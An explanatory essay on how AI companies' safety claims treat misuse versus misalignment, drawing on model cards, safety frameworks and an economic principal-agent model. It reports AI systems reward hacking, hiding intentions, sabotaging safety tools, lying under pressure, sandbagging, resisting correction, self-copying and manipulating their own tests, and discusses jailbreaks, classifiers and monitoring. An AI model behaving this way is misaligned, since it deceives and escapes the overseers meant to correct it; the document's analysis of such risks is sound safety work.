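# Misuse safeguards, misalignment, and what AI companies' safety claims rest on

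## Two kinds of risk in a company's safety claim

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, publish documents explaining why they judge a model's risk low enough to train, use or release it. That judgement is a safety claim, and it has to cover two kinds of risk. Misuse is a person causing harm with a model's help, for example by making a weapon. Misalignment is a model pursuing aims, or taking actions, that its developers and users did not intend.

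The evidence companies offer about the two risks can look very different. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports that the model answered 0% of the harmful chat requests in a test set, and 1 to 2% once testers added a trick to get round its training. xAI also runs an input filter, a separate check on what users type, and reports that it blocks almost all direct requests for restricted chemical and biological knowledge. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) describes the simple method behind such a figure. The company gives the filter a set of questions seeking that kind of knowledge and counts how many get through.

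Anthropic's February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* on its model Claude Opus 4.6 makes a different kind of claim. One section heading reads "No dangerous coherent misaligned goals, limited context-dependent misalignment". Anthropic argues for this judgement from its experience with earlier models, the incentives in training and tests before release. The tests matter, but nobody has a set of hidden aims to run through a filter to count how many it catches.

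### Misuse and misalignment

xAI divides its own risks in nearly the same way, under the names malicious use and loss of control, and xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) has an example of each. A terrorist group that wants help with a chemical weapon needs a model with advanced scientific knowledge. A rogue AI that copies itself out of the company's computers would have to manipulate people and hack systems. The terrorist has to ask for something, and the model can refuse. With the rogue AI no user has asked for anything harmful, so there is no request to refuse.

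Misalignment ranges from mild to severe. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from a Washington think tank, puts ordinary errors at the mild end, such as a model that tells someone to walk to the car wash to avoid the traffic. Models that exploit a loophole or conceal information because it advances some objective fall in the middle, where CSIS places the worst current cases. The most severe case would be a model with a lasting aim incompatible with human control. Researchers have not shown that any deployed model has such an aim, according to CSIS, though models in staged tests have concealed their abilities, resisted correction and used coercion. Safety claims are mostly about the severe end and the worse part of the middle, and no company promises a model free of error.

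Anthropic has since defined misalignment as "a latent property of a specific computation performed by a model", in a definition quoted by *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi's review of a long document that the company published in August 2026. A computation is misaligned if it influences the model's output, or plausibly could, and if a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic wrote for the model. The definition doesn't require that anyone be able to see the computation. A model could therefore be misaligned under this definition while every answer it gives looks fine, so a count of bad answers could not settle whether it is misaligned.

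The two risks can also overlap. In an Anthropic experiment that IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* recounts, researchers trained a model on real coding environments used in developing Claude. The model began to hide its intentions, sabotage safety tools and cooperate with malicious actors, although nobody had trained it to do so. Anthropic's November 2025 paper traces the behaviour to reward hacking, which means collecting the reward for a task without properly doing it. When such a model helps an attacker, the attacker is able to misuse it because its training went wrong.

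A milder case involves models that Anthropic did release. According to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 knowingly gave small amounts of support to chemical weapon efforts in certain tests where they operated a computer. Anthropic disclosed this in its sabotage report, which is mainly about what models do without malicious prompting. A filter that reads the model's answers might stop such help whatever its cause, so safeguards against misuse can also provide some protection against misalignment. But the filter would not stop a model from quietly writing bad code for its own developers.

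### Two ways to argue that a model is safe

A company can argue that its model lacks a dangerous ability, or that the model is safe despite having it. Stein-Perlman (2025) draws roughly this distinction in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*. He writes AI Lab Watch, a blog that follows AI companies' safety practices.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) calls the claim that a system lacks a dangerous ability an "inability argument" and sketches how a developer would make one. The developer first defines unacceptable risk, which in the paper's example is a chance of one in ten million or more, per year, of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. The developer then claims that the system could not cause serious harm even if it tried, breaks that claim into a list of specific abilities, and presents evidence that the system has none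 of them. The result is a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. The system is presumed unsafe until the argument is convincing. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation also write safety cases.

AI companies try to settle in advance which abilities matter by publishing a safety framework, a policy on which dangers the company tests for and what it will do about them. Most frameworks contain capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the company promises stronger protection. A model reaches OpenAI's biology threshold, for instance, if it could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that nine set capability thresholds. Buhl and colleagues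 point out that staying below a threshold is not enough for a safety case, because the company must also justify where it set the threshold.

An inability argument can cover both misuse and misalignment. A model that cannot plan an attack on a power grid cannot plan one for a criminal or on its own account. Once a model has the ability, the company has to address the two risks separately. Against misuse, it has to show that its safeguards (the filters, access limits and monitors that keep a capable model from causing harm) work. Safeguards can also help against misalignment, but there the other option Buhl and colleagues give, arguing that the system will not use its abilities to cause a catastrophe, becomes important. That is a claim about the model's propensity, meaning how likely it is to do something rather than whether it can.

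Companies do measure some propensities. xAI tested Grok 4 on MASK, a set of 1,000 questions. Testers give the model a reason to lie and compare its answers with its beliefs, which they establish separately. Grok 4 contradicted its beliefs on 43% of the questions. It answered at most 1% of harmful chat requests, with or without a jailbreak, and xAI concluded that it "overall presents a low risk for malicious use and loss of control".

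The 1% has a fairly clear bearing on malicious use, but it is much less clear whether a 43% rate of lying under pressure raises or lowers concern about loss of control. Stein-Perlman thinks xAI's approach misses the point, since a model can scheme subtly without lying in a test like this one.

### The change of 2025

Until May 2025, all four companies based their safety claims about biological weapons on their models' inability to help with them. By the end of August, each company had at least one model for which it no longer relied on that argument.

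Anthropic was the first to act. It had decided that Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not need its stricter protections, called ASL-3, but when it released Claude Opus 4 in May, it wrote that it "could not rule out the need" for them. *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, the announcement, explains that the company had not established whether the model crossed the threshold and preferred to have the protections running before it knew.

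Those protections centre on classifiers, which are separate models that read requests or answers and block those they flag as dangerous. Anthropic trained its own on artificial examples of harmful and harmless exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. Anthropic worries mainly about universal jailbreaks, which work consistently enough for an attacker to extract a long chain of instructions. It does not try to block single, commonly available facts, such as the chemical formula for sarin.

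OpenAI followed on 17 July with ChatGPT agent, a model that browses the web and runs code on a user's behalf. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) treats the launch as "High" in biology and chemistry, but says the company has no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It was the first OpenAI launch with that label, as Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* noted. The system card for OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-5, has nearly the same wording.

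Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), published on 1 August, shows how such a decision is made. A model crosses the threshold in question if it gives an actor with few resources significant help that substantially increases their ability to cause a mass casualty event. Eight internal and seven external experts probed the model on specific attack scenarios and estimated how much it would raise an attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save. They found that it helped substantially in some parts of the process, compared with web searches. In interim results, outside testers still found inconsistencies and errors that only an expert would catch. Google DeepMind left open whether the model had crossed the threshold. It added safeguards and had an internal council review a safety case based on them before launch.

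On 20 August xAI reported that Grok 4 had scored 60 to 71%, depending on the version, on a test of practical virology. Human experts score 22%. The company described the model's biology as "expert-level" and said it had put filters for biological and chemical weapons on all its products. Stein-Perlman notes that xAI had released Grok 4 in July and acknowledged the need for these safeguards only in August.

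The four companies stopped claiming that their models would not let someone build a weapon, though none said that its model would. Their safety claims then depended on whether their safeguards worked. Stein-Perlman thinks the earlier position was weak anyway. The companies had said that their previous models lacked dangerous biological abilities, but in his view their test reports did not show it.

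The simplest measure of a safeguard is the refusal rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model declines. This rate depends on which requests are in the test. On OpenAI's older test set, ChatGPT agent avoided unsafe answers at least 98.8% of the time in every category, and the company wrote that the set no longer gave a useful signal. On a harder set modelled on real conversations, the scores ranged from 80% to 99%. Stein-Perlman found that Grok 4 did not refuse direct requests about synthesising sarin, despite its near-perfect test results, but acknowledged that xAI might have meant its filters to be narrow.

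The companies made no comparable move on misalignment that summer. Google DeepMind still used an inability argument in the Deep Think card. The model solved 3 of 11 situational awareness challenges, which tested whether it could work out its own situation and act on it, and 1 of 4 stealth challenges, which tested whether it could get round basic oversight without arousing suspicion. The company concluded that the model lacked the skills to undermine human control. OpenAI said nothing about misalignment when it launched ChatGPT agent, according to *ChatGPT Agent*, a critical post from the following week. In November, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) listed four risk domains and, separately, an "exploratory approach" to misalignment.

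Anthropic went further in 2026 with its risk reports, which assess the overall risk from its models and give the reasoning. The February *Risk Report* (2026) has a long chapter on sabotage. In the 186-page August edition, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports. The post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* describes Anthropic's treatment of misalignment as more formal than its treatment of automated research or of chemical and biological weapons, though Anthropic still expresses its estimate as a word on a scale.

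### Stolen weights

A third concern, theft of the model's weights, affects both risks. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and whoever holds them can run the model. While the model stays on the company's servers, every request passes through the company's classifiers and monitors. A thief with a copy can run the model without them and can easily disable its refusals too. A company that relies on safeguards against misuse therefore has to keep the weights from the people whose requests it blocks.

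Anthropic described more than 100 security controls in May 2025. One limits how fast data can leave its systems. Model weights are so large that copying them out under this limit would take time, giving the company a chance to notice. Google DeepMind reported meeting level 2 of a security scale from the research institute RAND. Stein-Perlman thought that level was too low even for 2025 models, and he found xAI's claim to be secure against motivated non-state attackers very implausible. The same controls also matter for misalignment, because a model that tried to copy itself out would have to get past them.

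Stein-Perlman considers misuse of hosted models a smaller problem than theft or misalignment, and one that companies largely know how to solve. Critics more broadly argue that companies concentrate on misuse because they can count blocked requests and successful attacks, while they have no comparable measure of the risk that a model acts against their intentions. These critics say that when companies call a model safe overall, the claim rests mainly on evidence about misuse.

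## The argument that measurable risks draw more attention

The critics are making four claims at once, and someone could accept some of them while rejecting others.

The critics first claim that companies concentrate their safety work on misuse. Figures for the staff, money and computing power devoted to each risk would settle this, and the critics would be wrong if misalignment received as much as misuse. A company's publications are weaker evidence, because it may write at length about its filters while spending more on something else. For example, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists alignment tests and close monitoring for models in internal use, and protection against both misuse and misalignment for released ones, but an outsider cannot tell from this list where most of the effort goes.

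The critics also claim that misuse is easier to measure than misalignment. CSIS gives one reason this may be true: a model may behave differently when it has memory, tools, a role to play or reason to believe that someone is testing it, so no set of tests can cover everything it might do. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (2024) borrows two standards from statistics. A measure is reliable if it gives consistent results, and valid if it accurately reflects what it is supposed to measure. A filter's block rate can be very reliable and still be a poor measure of what a determined attacker would get past the filter. The critics' claim would fail if misuse figures turned out to be mostly invalid in this way, or if someone built a misalignment test with a known probability of detecting a real fault.

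The argument also claims that companies concentrate on misuse because they can measure it. This causal claim depends on both of the claims above, but it could be false even if they are true. Companies might have chosen misuse for other reasons and become good at measuring it afterwards, since tests cost money and companies pay for tests of the risks they already care about. The causal claim would fail if companies did not shift their effort when measurement improved.

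Finally, the critics say that a company's overall safety claim relies on the part it has measured. A reader can test this by removing the evidence about misuse from a company's argument and checking whether the rest still supports the conclusion about misalignment. If it does, the critics are wrong about that company. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, describes full safety cases as something the company is still working towards and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. A less rigorous argument could still pass this test if it addressed misalignment directly.

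### Who makes the causal claim

Stein-Perlman ranks misuse below misalignment and theft, based on how much each risk matters and how hard it is to prevent. He argues that a company only has to stop its model from adding to what attackers can already get from openly published models, stolen ones and ones with weak safeguards. He also expects everyone to notice that misuse is serious before it becomes catastrophic, and companies could then stop offering the models widely. He worries most that a future misaligned model used inside a company will hack the data centre or get round its safeguards. He doesn't say that companies concentrate on misuse because it is easy to measure.

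Future of Being Human's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* comes closest to stating the causal claim. It is a preprint that its author posted on his blog after rewriting a draft by an Anthropic model. It compares documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026, and identifies measurability, severity, auditability and competitive cost as four filters that determine which risks remain in the frameworks companies write for themselves. Comparing documents can show which risks dropped out, but it can't easily show which filter removed them.

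The preprint's opening example, persuasion, illustrates the difficulty. OpenAI's first framework, in December 2023, rated persuasion on its own scale from low to critical. OpenAI dropped the category in the April 2025 version, saying that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm, which is the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Since OpenAI already had a scale for persuasion, severity explains the removal better than measurability does. New law explains why much of the category returned in May 2026, as "harmful manipulation", in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is also the company's public summary under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

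OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) provides more direct evidence. A danger must meet five criteria before OpenAI makes it a "Tracked Category", the kind it tests for most closely. The danger must be measurable, meaning that OpenAI can build or adopt tests of abilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm". It must also be plausible, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI's announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, describes tracked categories as areas where the company has "mature evaluations and ongoing safeguards".

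Several dangers closely related to misalignment did not qualify, and OpenAI put them in a lower tier for research. They include sandbagging, when a model performs differently on a test from how it would in real use, and undermining safeguards, for example by deceiving the people who oversee it. OpenAI said that some abilities in this tier need more study before anyone can measure them rigorously and that others cause no direct harm themselves.

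OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological weapons, a misuse risk, to the research tier. It made AI self-improvement, which could make AI harder for people to control, a tracked category. A company that simply put misuse ahead of every other risk would probably have done the opposite. OpenAI wrote that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and that it had separate tests for self-improvement. Both remarks fit the argument that measurable risks draw more attention. But OpenAI also pointed to the physical barriers to building a nuclear weapon, and described self-improvement as a distinct and possibly irremediable danger, so measurability may not have affected either decision.

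This shows that measurability affects which list one company puts a danger on, but not how much it affects the work. No known study tests the wider causal claim.

### A model from economics

The theory behind the claim long predates the AI companies. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Holmstrom and Milgrom studied what happens when one person (the principal) pays another (the agent) to do several things but can measure only some of them. Their best-known example is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. Opponents of such schemes feared that teachers would drill the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

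A simple version of the model needs only two tasks. Let t1 be the agent's effort on the measured task and t2 the effort on the unmeasured one. The principal pays b for each unit of t1 and nothing for t2. Effort costs the agent (t1 + t2)²/2, so every additional unit is more tiring than the last, whichever task it goes to. The agent's gain is then

b·t1 − (t1 + t2)²/2

Moving a unit of effort from t2 to t1 leaves the cost unchanged and earns the agent another b. The agent therefore sets t2 = 0, and the gain becomes b·t1 − t1²/2, which is largest when t1 = b. Raising b increases the measured work but leaves the unmeasured work at zero. This is true however much the principal values t2, because that value is not part of the agent's gain.

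In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker may enjoy working up to some limit even without a bonus, and on a fixed wage will divide that time however the employer asks. They apply this to a builder who renovates a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not whether he is careful. If the job is worthless without care, the best contract pays no bonus for punctuality, because any such bonus would draw all of the builder's attention to the deadline.

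The trouble comes from the two tasks competing for effort, which they need not do. In a more general version the best reward for the measured task is a fraction with this numerator:

B1 − B2·C12/C22

B1 and B2 are what a little more of the measured and unmeasured task is worth to the principal. C22 is how quickly additional work on the unmeasured task becomes more costly, and C12 is how much work on one task raises the cost of additional work on the other. When the tasks compete, C12 is positive, and the principal should reward the measured task less. When work on one makes the other cheaper, C12 is negative and the principal should reward it more. (The denominator grows with the noise in the measure and with the agent's dislike of risk.)

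Some work on misuse safeguards may well help with misalignment too. A company that has built a system for monitoring its users has a head start on monitoring its own models. But artificial conversations about nerve agents, which are useful for training a filter, probably don't help much with a model's hidden aims.

### Principals and agents in an AI company

The principal-agent model fits an AI company in at least two ways. The company's leaders can be the principal and its safety staff the agents, in which case the reward might be promotion, praise or a bigger team. Or the public, customers and governments can be the principal and the company their agent, with trust, sales or permission to keep operating as the reward. Even without a bonus for each blocked request, it is enough to create the incentive if a model card reporting a 1% failure rate on harmful requests earns the company credit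 that an honest paragraph about the AI's possible hidden aims does not.

The critics' argument mostly treats the company as the agent in a principal-agent model, and the implication for the public would be uncomfortable. If people give companies a lot of credit for high block rates, companies may do less work on misalignment than if people ignored block rates altogether.

The model fits AI companies imperfectly in several ways. Some staff care about misalignment for its own sake. If an agent in the simple version values each unit of unmeasured work, t2, at v without any reward from others, and v is larger than b, the agent does only the unmeasured work. Real people would do some of both, so the strict prediction of t2 = 0 is plainly too strong for AI companies. Stein-Perlman, who is critical of all these companies, credits Anthropic with good work on misalignment.

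A company can also give the unmeasured task to a different team, as Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend. In their model, the employer does best to give the tasks that are easiest to measure to one worker, with strong rewards, and the tasks that are hardest to measure to another, with weaker rewards and less strenuous work. Then nobody who works on the hard-to-measure tasks gains by neglecting them. Holmstrom and Milgrom warn that their model exaggerates how freely an employer can split up jobs, since the same person often has to produce something both quickly and well.

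A separate team also depends on leaders continuing to fund it. In August 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) recounted a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

An employer who can't measure a task can also use rules instead of rewards, by limiting what else the agent does with the time. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that large organisations rely heavily on such limits. A safety framework can have a similar effect if the company keeps to it. OpenAI requires safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use of any model that reaches its "High" level in hacking ability. Staff have to do that work even if it doesn't produce a figure that impresses outsiders.

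Measurement can also harm performance on the measured task. Goodhart's law, from the British economist Charles Goodhart in 1975, holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control, or, in the popular version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The American psychologist Donald Campbell argued in the same decade that the more a decision depends on a social statistic, the more people corrupt the number and the activity behind it. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in South Carolina who gave her pupils the answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating. A developer could raise a refusal rate more innocently, by training on requests that closely resemble those in the test. Neglect of an unmeasured task is a different problem, because a company could have perfectly accurate misuse figures and still do too little about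 misalignment.

### What a better misuse figure does to total risk

The cost of neglect is easiest to see with numbers. The following ones are invented, and no company has published them.

Suppose a company estimates the chance of a catastrophe from misuse at 1%, then installs better filters that reduce it to 0.1%. It estimates the chance of a catastrophe from misalignment at between 0.1% and 5%, and nothing it has done changes that. Because these chances are small, the total is approximately their sum.

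| | Misuse | Misalignment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new filters | 1% | 0.1–5% | 1.1–6% |
| After the new filters | 0.1% | 0.1–5% | 0.2–5.1% |

Misuse risk has fallen by nine tenths. Total risk has fallen by about four fifths if misalignment risk is at the bottom of its range, but by only about a seventh if it is at the top, and the company can't tell which. Even perfect filters would lower the total by only another 0.1 percentage points, while evidence that misalignment risk was no higher than 1% would lower the top of the total's range from 5.1% to 1.1%.

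The filters still removed 0.9 percentage points of risk in either case. The example doesn't show that the company should have spent the money differently, because that depends on how much the same money would have reduced the risk from misalignment. But the company cannot present the fall from 1% to 0.1% as a measure of how safe the model is.

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer complain that AI companies' safety frameworks identify particular risks without estimating the total or specifying how much risk would be acceptable. They wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that is very pessimistic about advanced AI, and reviewed frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI that date from 2023 to 2025. They compare the task to walking through a minefield, where one has to avoid the mines one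 can detect, get better at detecting mines, and somehow avoid those one can't detect yet. In most of the frameworks, the companies attempt the first of these, but they include almost nothing that deals with the last.

Companies might reply that a number for misalignment would be a guess. Collman and colleagues want the guess anyway, with its uncertainty stated, so that others can dispute it. This seems right to me if the guess is given as a range, but a range as wide as the one in the table mostly shows how little the company knows.

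### Other reasons to focus on misuse

Companies could concentrate on misuse for good reasons that have little to do with counting.

Misuse may come sooner than misalignment. Experts surveyed for MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* named weaponisation, competitive dynamics and dangerous capabilities as the three most severe risks for 2025 to 2030, though dangerous capabilities could lead to harm with or without a malicious user. Company frameworks have similarly treated misuse as the earlier risk. Collman and colleagues quote an Anthropic framework that gives a system trying to subvert its operators' goals as an example of a future risk, and a Google DeepMind one that says it "primarily addresses misuse risk". In its section on deceptive models, Google DeepMind tries to identify the level of ability at which that danger might begin. On this view, a company with limited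 staff should deal first with what its current models might help someone do.

The argument was stronger when those frameworks were new. Collman and colleagues point out that Anthropic demonstrated the supposedly future behaviour in one of its own models only a couple of months later. The argument also assumes that a company can wait until misalignment becomes urgent and then solve it in time. That is doubtful if, as Stein-Perlman believes, misalignment is the much harder problem and almost all the risk comes from more powerful future models.

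Misuse also involves attackers who can be described. OpenAI considers a novice trying to make a biological weapon, and it tests its models on five stages of that person's work, from the idea to the release. Someone who knows the stages can look for the best place to interrupt them. It is much less clear who or what to defend against when a model acts on its own. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its understanding of how a model might copy itself and survive unaided was not yet mature enough for a tracked category. An engineer could reasonably say that a threat has to be described before anyone can measure it or defend against it. If so, misuse is easier to measure and gets more attention because it is easier to describe, and the measurability does not cause the attention.

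The law is another possible explanation. Companies have to answer governments' questions, and the return of persuasion in 2026 suggests that these questions can change what companies cover. But this explanation does not always predict more attention to misuse. California has sued OpenAI, and according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general cites 80 incidents as showing a "loss of control". If companies follow governments, their attention should now be moving towards misalignment.

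I find the argument from working remedies the most persuasive. A company should spend its next dollar where it removes the most risk, even if another risk is larger. In the invented example, the filters removed 0.9 points of misuse risk. If the same money would have removed only 0.2 points of misalignment risk, the filters were the better use of it, even if the misalignment risk was five times as large to begin with. Stein-Perlman agrees that companies largely know how to prevent misuse of hosted models, but he sees this as a reason to worry more about the other risks.

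Still, this argument also depends partly on measurability, because a company needs some way to know that a remedy works. OpenAI tells its staff to identify a way to measure each safeguard's effectiveness and to set a level the safeguard must reach. An effective remedy for misalignment that nobody could test would look like a poor use of resources.

Collman and colleagues have a less flattering explanation. They suspect that companies are under pressure to avoid making an honest estimate of total risk, because it would put off investors and make politicians question whether the companies should exist. They admit they can only guess how much of the gap comes from motivated reasoning rather than honest mistakes or habit. If they are right, better tests for misalignment would not help much, because companies would have reasons not to run them or publish the results.

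### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations differ in what they predict when only one thing changes.

| Main reason for the focus on misuse | A good misalignment test appears, without any incident | A serious incident happens, without any new test |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse is easier to measure | Work on misalignment increases | Little change |
| Misuse comes sooner | Little change, unless the test finds a present danger | Work on misalignment increases |
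| Attackers are easier to describe | Little change | Work increases if the incident shows how harm would happen |
| Governments ask about it | Little change until they ask for results | Work increases if they start asking |
| Its remedies work | Work increases if the test shows that a remedy works | Little change |
| Companies avoid bad news | Companies publish few results | Work increases as far as outsiders force it |

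Events in the summer of 2026 came close to what the right-hand column describes. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI then agreed to let four outside organisations study its models and monitoring. ITPro attributes the agreement to political pressure. One of the four, Apollo Research, will examine whether models could work covertly against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. This large shift of attention towards misalignment followed an incident and a public outcry, which counts against the idea that companies respond only to measurable risks.

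But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's rewrite of its framework also came after its Astra model, at about the same time, approached a critical threshold for hacking ability, which is measured by tests. The article also reports that the company's new monitoring requires about 20% more computing. Incidents are easy to count too, as California's figure of 80 shows, so a breach may prompt a company to act partly because it gives critics a number to cite.

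A cleaner comparison would stay within one kind of risk. Researchers could take several misalignment dangers that experts consider about equally serious and equally near in time, some with good tests and some without, and see which get the most staff and computing power over the following years. They could do the same for misuse dangers, such as biological and nuclear weapons. If the dangers with good tests got more resources in both groups, even where laws and remedies were similar, the critics would have real evidence for their causal claim. Researchers would also need to know whether the tests or the resources came first, since companies may build tests for what they already care about.

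## What safety frameworks require, and how outside experts grade them

If the critics are right, companies' safety frameworks should contain firmer promises about misuse than about misalignment. The current frameworks mostly do, but the gap has narrowed since 2025, and the misuse promises contain fewer numbers than one might expect.

### Anthropic promises a safeguard and a report

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is now in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July. For each level of dangerous ability, the policy gives Anthropic's own plan and a recommendation for the whole industry.

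One level concerns known chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches it if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. The promise covers classifiers at least as robust as its first "Constitutional Classifiers", access controls for trusted users exempt from the filters, bug bounties (rewards for people who find flaws) and red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker.

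Someone could check this promise by running the same attacks against the old and new classifiers and comparing how many get through. The first classifiers therefore set a minimum standard, though that standard is only as good as they were.

Another level concerns misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate ability to pursue goals and hide what they do. It must be plausible that such a system could commit sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic thinks that, in the near term, this is most likely to happen inside AI companies, where models could influence how developers train their successors and what evidence people use to judge their safety.

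Anthropic's own plan for this level is to use its risk reports to describe its systems' capabilities and propensities, its monitoring and the overall level of risk. The plan sets no minimum standard for the monitoring and no test that a model has to pass. Anthropic could keep this promise even if its monitoring was poor, as long as it reported that accurately. Its promise about classifiers is stricter, because reporting that they had got worse would not fulfil it.

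The reports constrain Anthropic a little. It promises to keep its practices in line with what a report describes, or to track and report noteworthy changes, so it would break its own policy if it described a monitoring system in a report and then switched it off without reporting the change. It has to publish a report every three to six months. It also has to publish a separate analysis within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly more misalignment risk than those it has already analysed in public.

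Anthropic gives no guarantee against either weapons misuse or misalignment. It says that attackers seeking weapons continually adapt, and that the technology may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing for misalignment. The second problem is worse for anyone relying on a safety claim, because a model that manipulates its tests may leave the company with results that look fine, whereas an attacker who gets past a filter shows that the filter failed.

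### What Anthropic asks of everyone

The recommendations for the industry are split much more evenly between misuse and misalignment. A developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using its products or stealing its weights, and that its AI systems will not carry out the kind of sabotage described above.

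Anthropic says the argument about sabotage can start simply and rely heavily on what the model is unable to do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, Anthropic expects the argument to use some combination of internal barriers and code review that limit opportunities for sabotage, tests showing that the model can't sabotage anything unnoticed, monitoring of its behaviour inside the company, and evidence that it isn't inclined to deceive or sabotage its users. Critics want roughly this kind of safety case for misalignment.

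But Anthropic doesn't commit to meeting these recommendations if its competitors don't. Its earlier policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. It now argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It therefore treats the recommendations as a goal, which it expects to meet for both known weapons and misalignment.

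The recommendations become binding in some circumstances. If Anthropic has a model that can automate AI research, or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development as needed until it has that argument or no longer thinks it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all the competitors with such models can make strong arguments of this kind, it will match or exceed their overall reduction in risk. Anthropic acknowledges that it may often be unable to tell whether either condition applies.

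The change removed an unconditional commitment on both misuse and misalignment. The promise about classifiers still covers misuse, but the only remaining promise on misalignment at this level is to report.

### When AI does the research

Anthropic makes additional commitments about misalignment that apply once AI can automate research. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers for no more than about five times what they cost. AI progress also crosses the threshold if it accelerates dramatically for reasons probably related to automated research.

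Anthropic defines dramatic acceleration as double the usual rate of progress, meaning two years of progress in one. If developers normally use 3 times as much computing power each year and make their methods 3 times as efficient, the gain in a normal year is 9-fold. Fitting two such years into one gives a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold, not 18-fold.

For this level, Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by employees or models. It will also assess its models' propensities systematically, partly through interpretability, the attempt to read what a model is doing from its internal activity, and partly through red-teaming to test whether its own auditing methods work. These are real commitments on misalignment, but the plan's clearest performance target concerns misuse. Anthropic wants its own red team to become better at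 finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes combined.

Anthropic also recommends a stricter standard of evidence at this stage, because AI systems might by then be doing much of the research behind a company's risk assessment and might be very good at deception. It recommends that developers follow "very high evidentiary standards" and carefully consider whether AI systems could have manipulated much of the key evidence. This is a sensible response to a problem that hardly exists for misuse, since terrorists don't help produce the company's risk assessment.

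Deciding when the stricter standard begins is difficult. Anthropic has revised the threshold more than once in 2026 and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". In July it clarified that the threshold for acceleration is not met if AI makes research much faster than it would otherwise be but other factors slow it down enough to keep overall progress constant. A company could then have models doing a large share of its safety research, short of replacing its whole research staff, before the stricter standard applied.

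Anthropic must get an outside review when a report covers a model that can automate research and the public version omits information that outsiders would need to judge the report's conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, can request a review at other times. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and should understand how tests can mislead. They publish their disagreements, but Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate.

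### Google DeepMind's misalignment threshold

In September 2025, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) did not include misalignment in its list of risk domains. The company described two levels of dangerous reasoning ability related to misalignment, but called them exploratory and "intended for illustration only". It set explicit risk acceptance criteria, the conditions under which it would judge a risk low enough to proceed, for misuse and for models that speed up AI research, but not for these two levels.

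That no longer holds. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, came out on 17 April and was still the newest version on the company's list in late July. It groups misalignment with AI research in one domain and gives it a "Tracked Capability Level". A model reaches this level if it has enough situational awareness and stealth that, without additional safeguards, the company can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control.

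The definition is almost the same as that of the lower of the two levels from 2025, but Google DeepMind now promises to periodically assess the remaining misalignment risk. This includes the risk from its own high-risk internal uses, such as building security infrastructure or automating AI research. If it finds the risk from internal use unacceptable, it will add safeguards, such as monitoring the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering.

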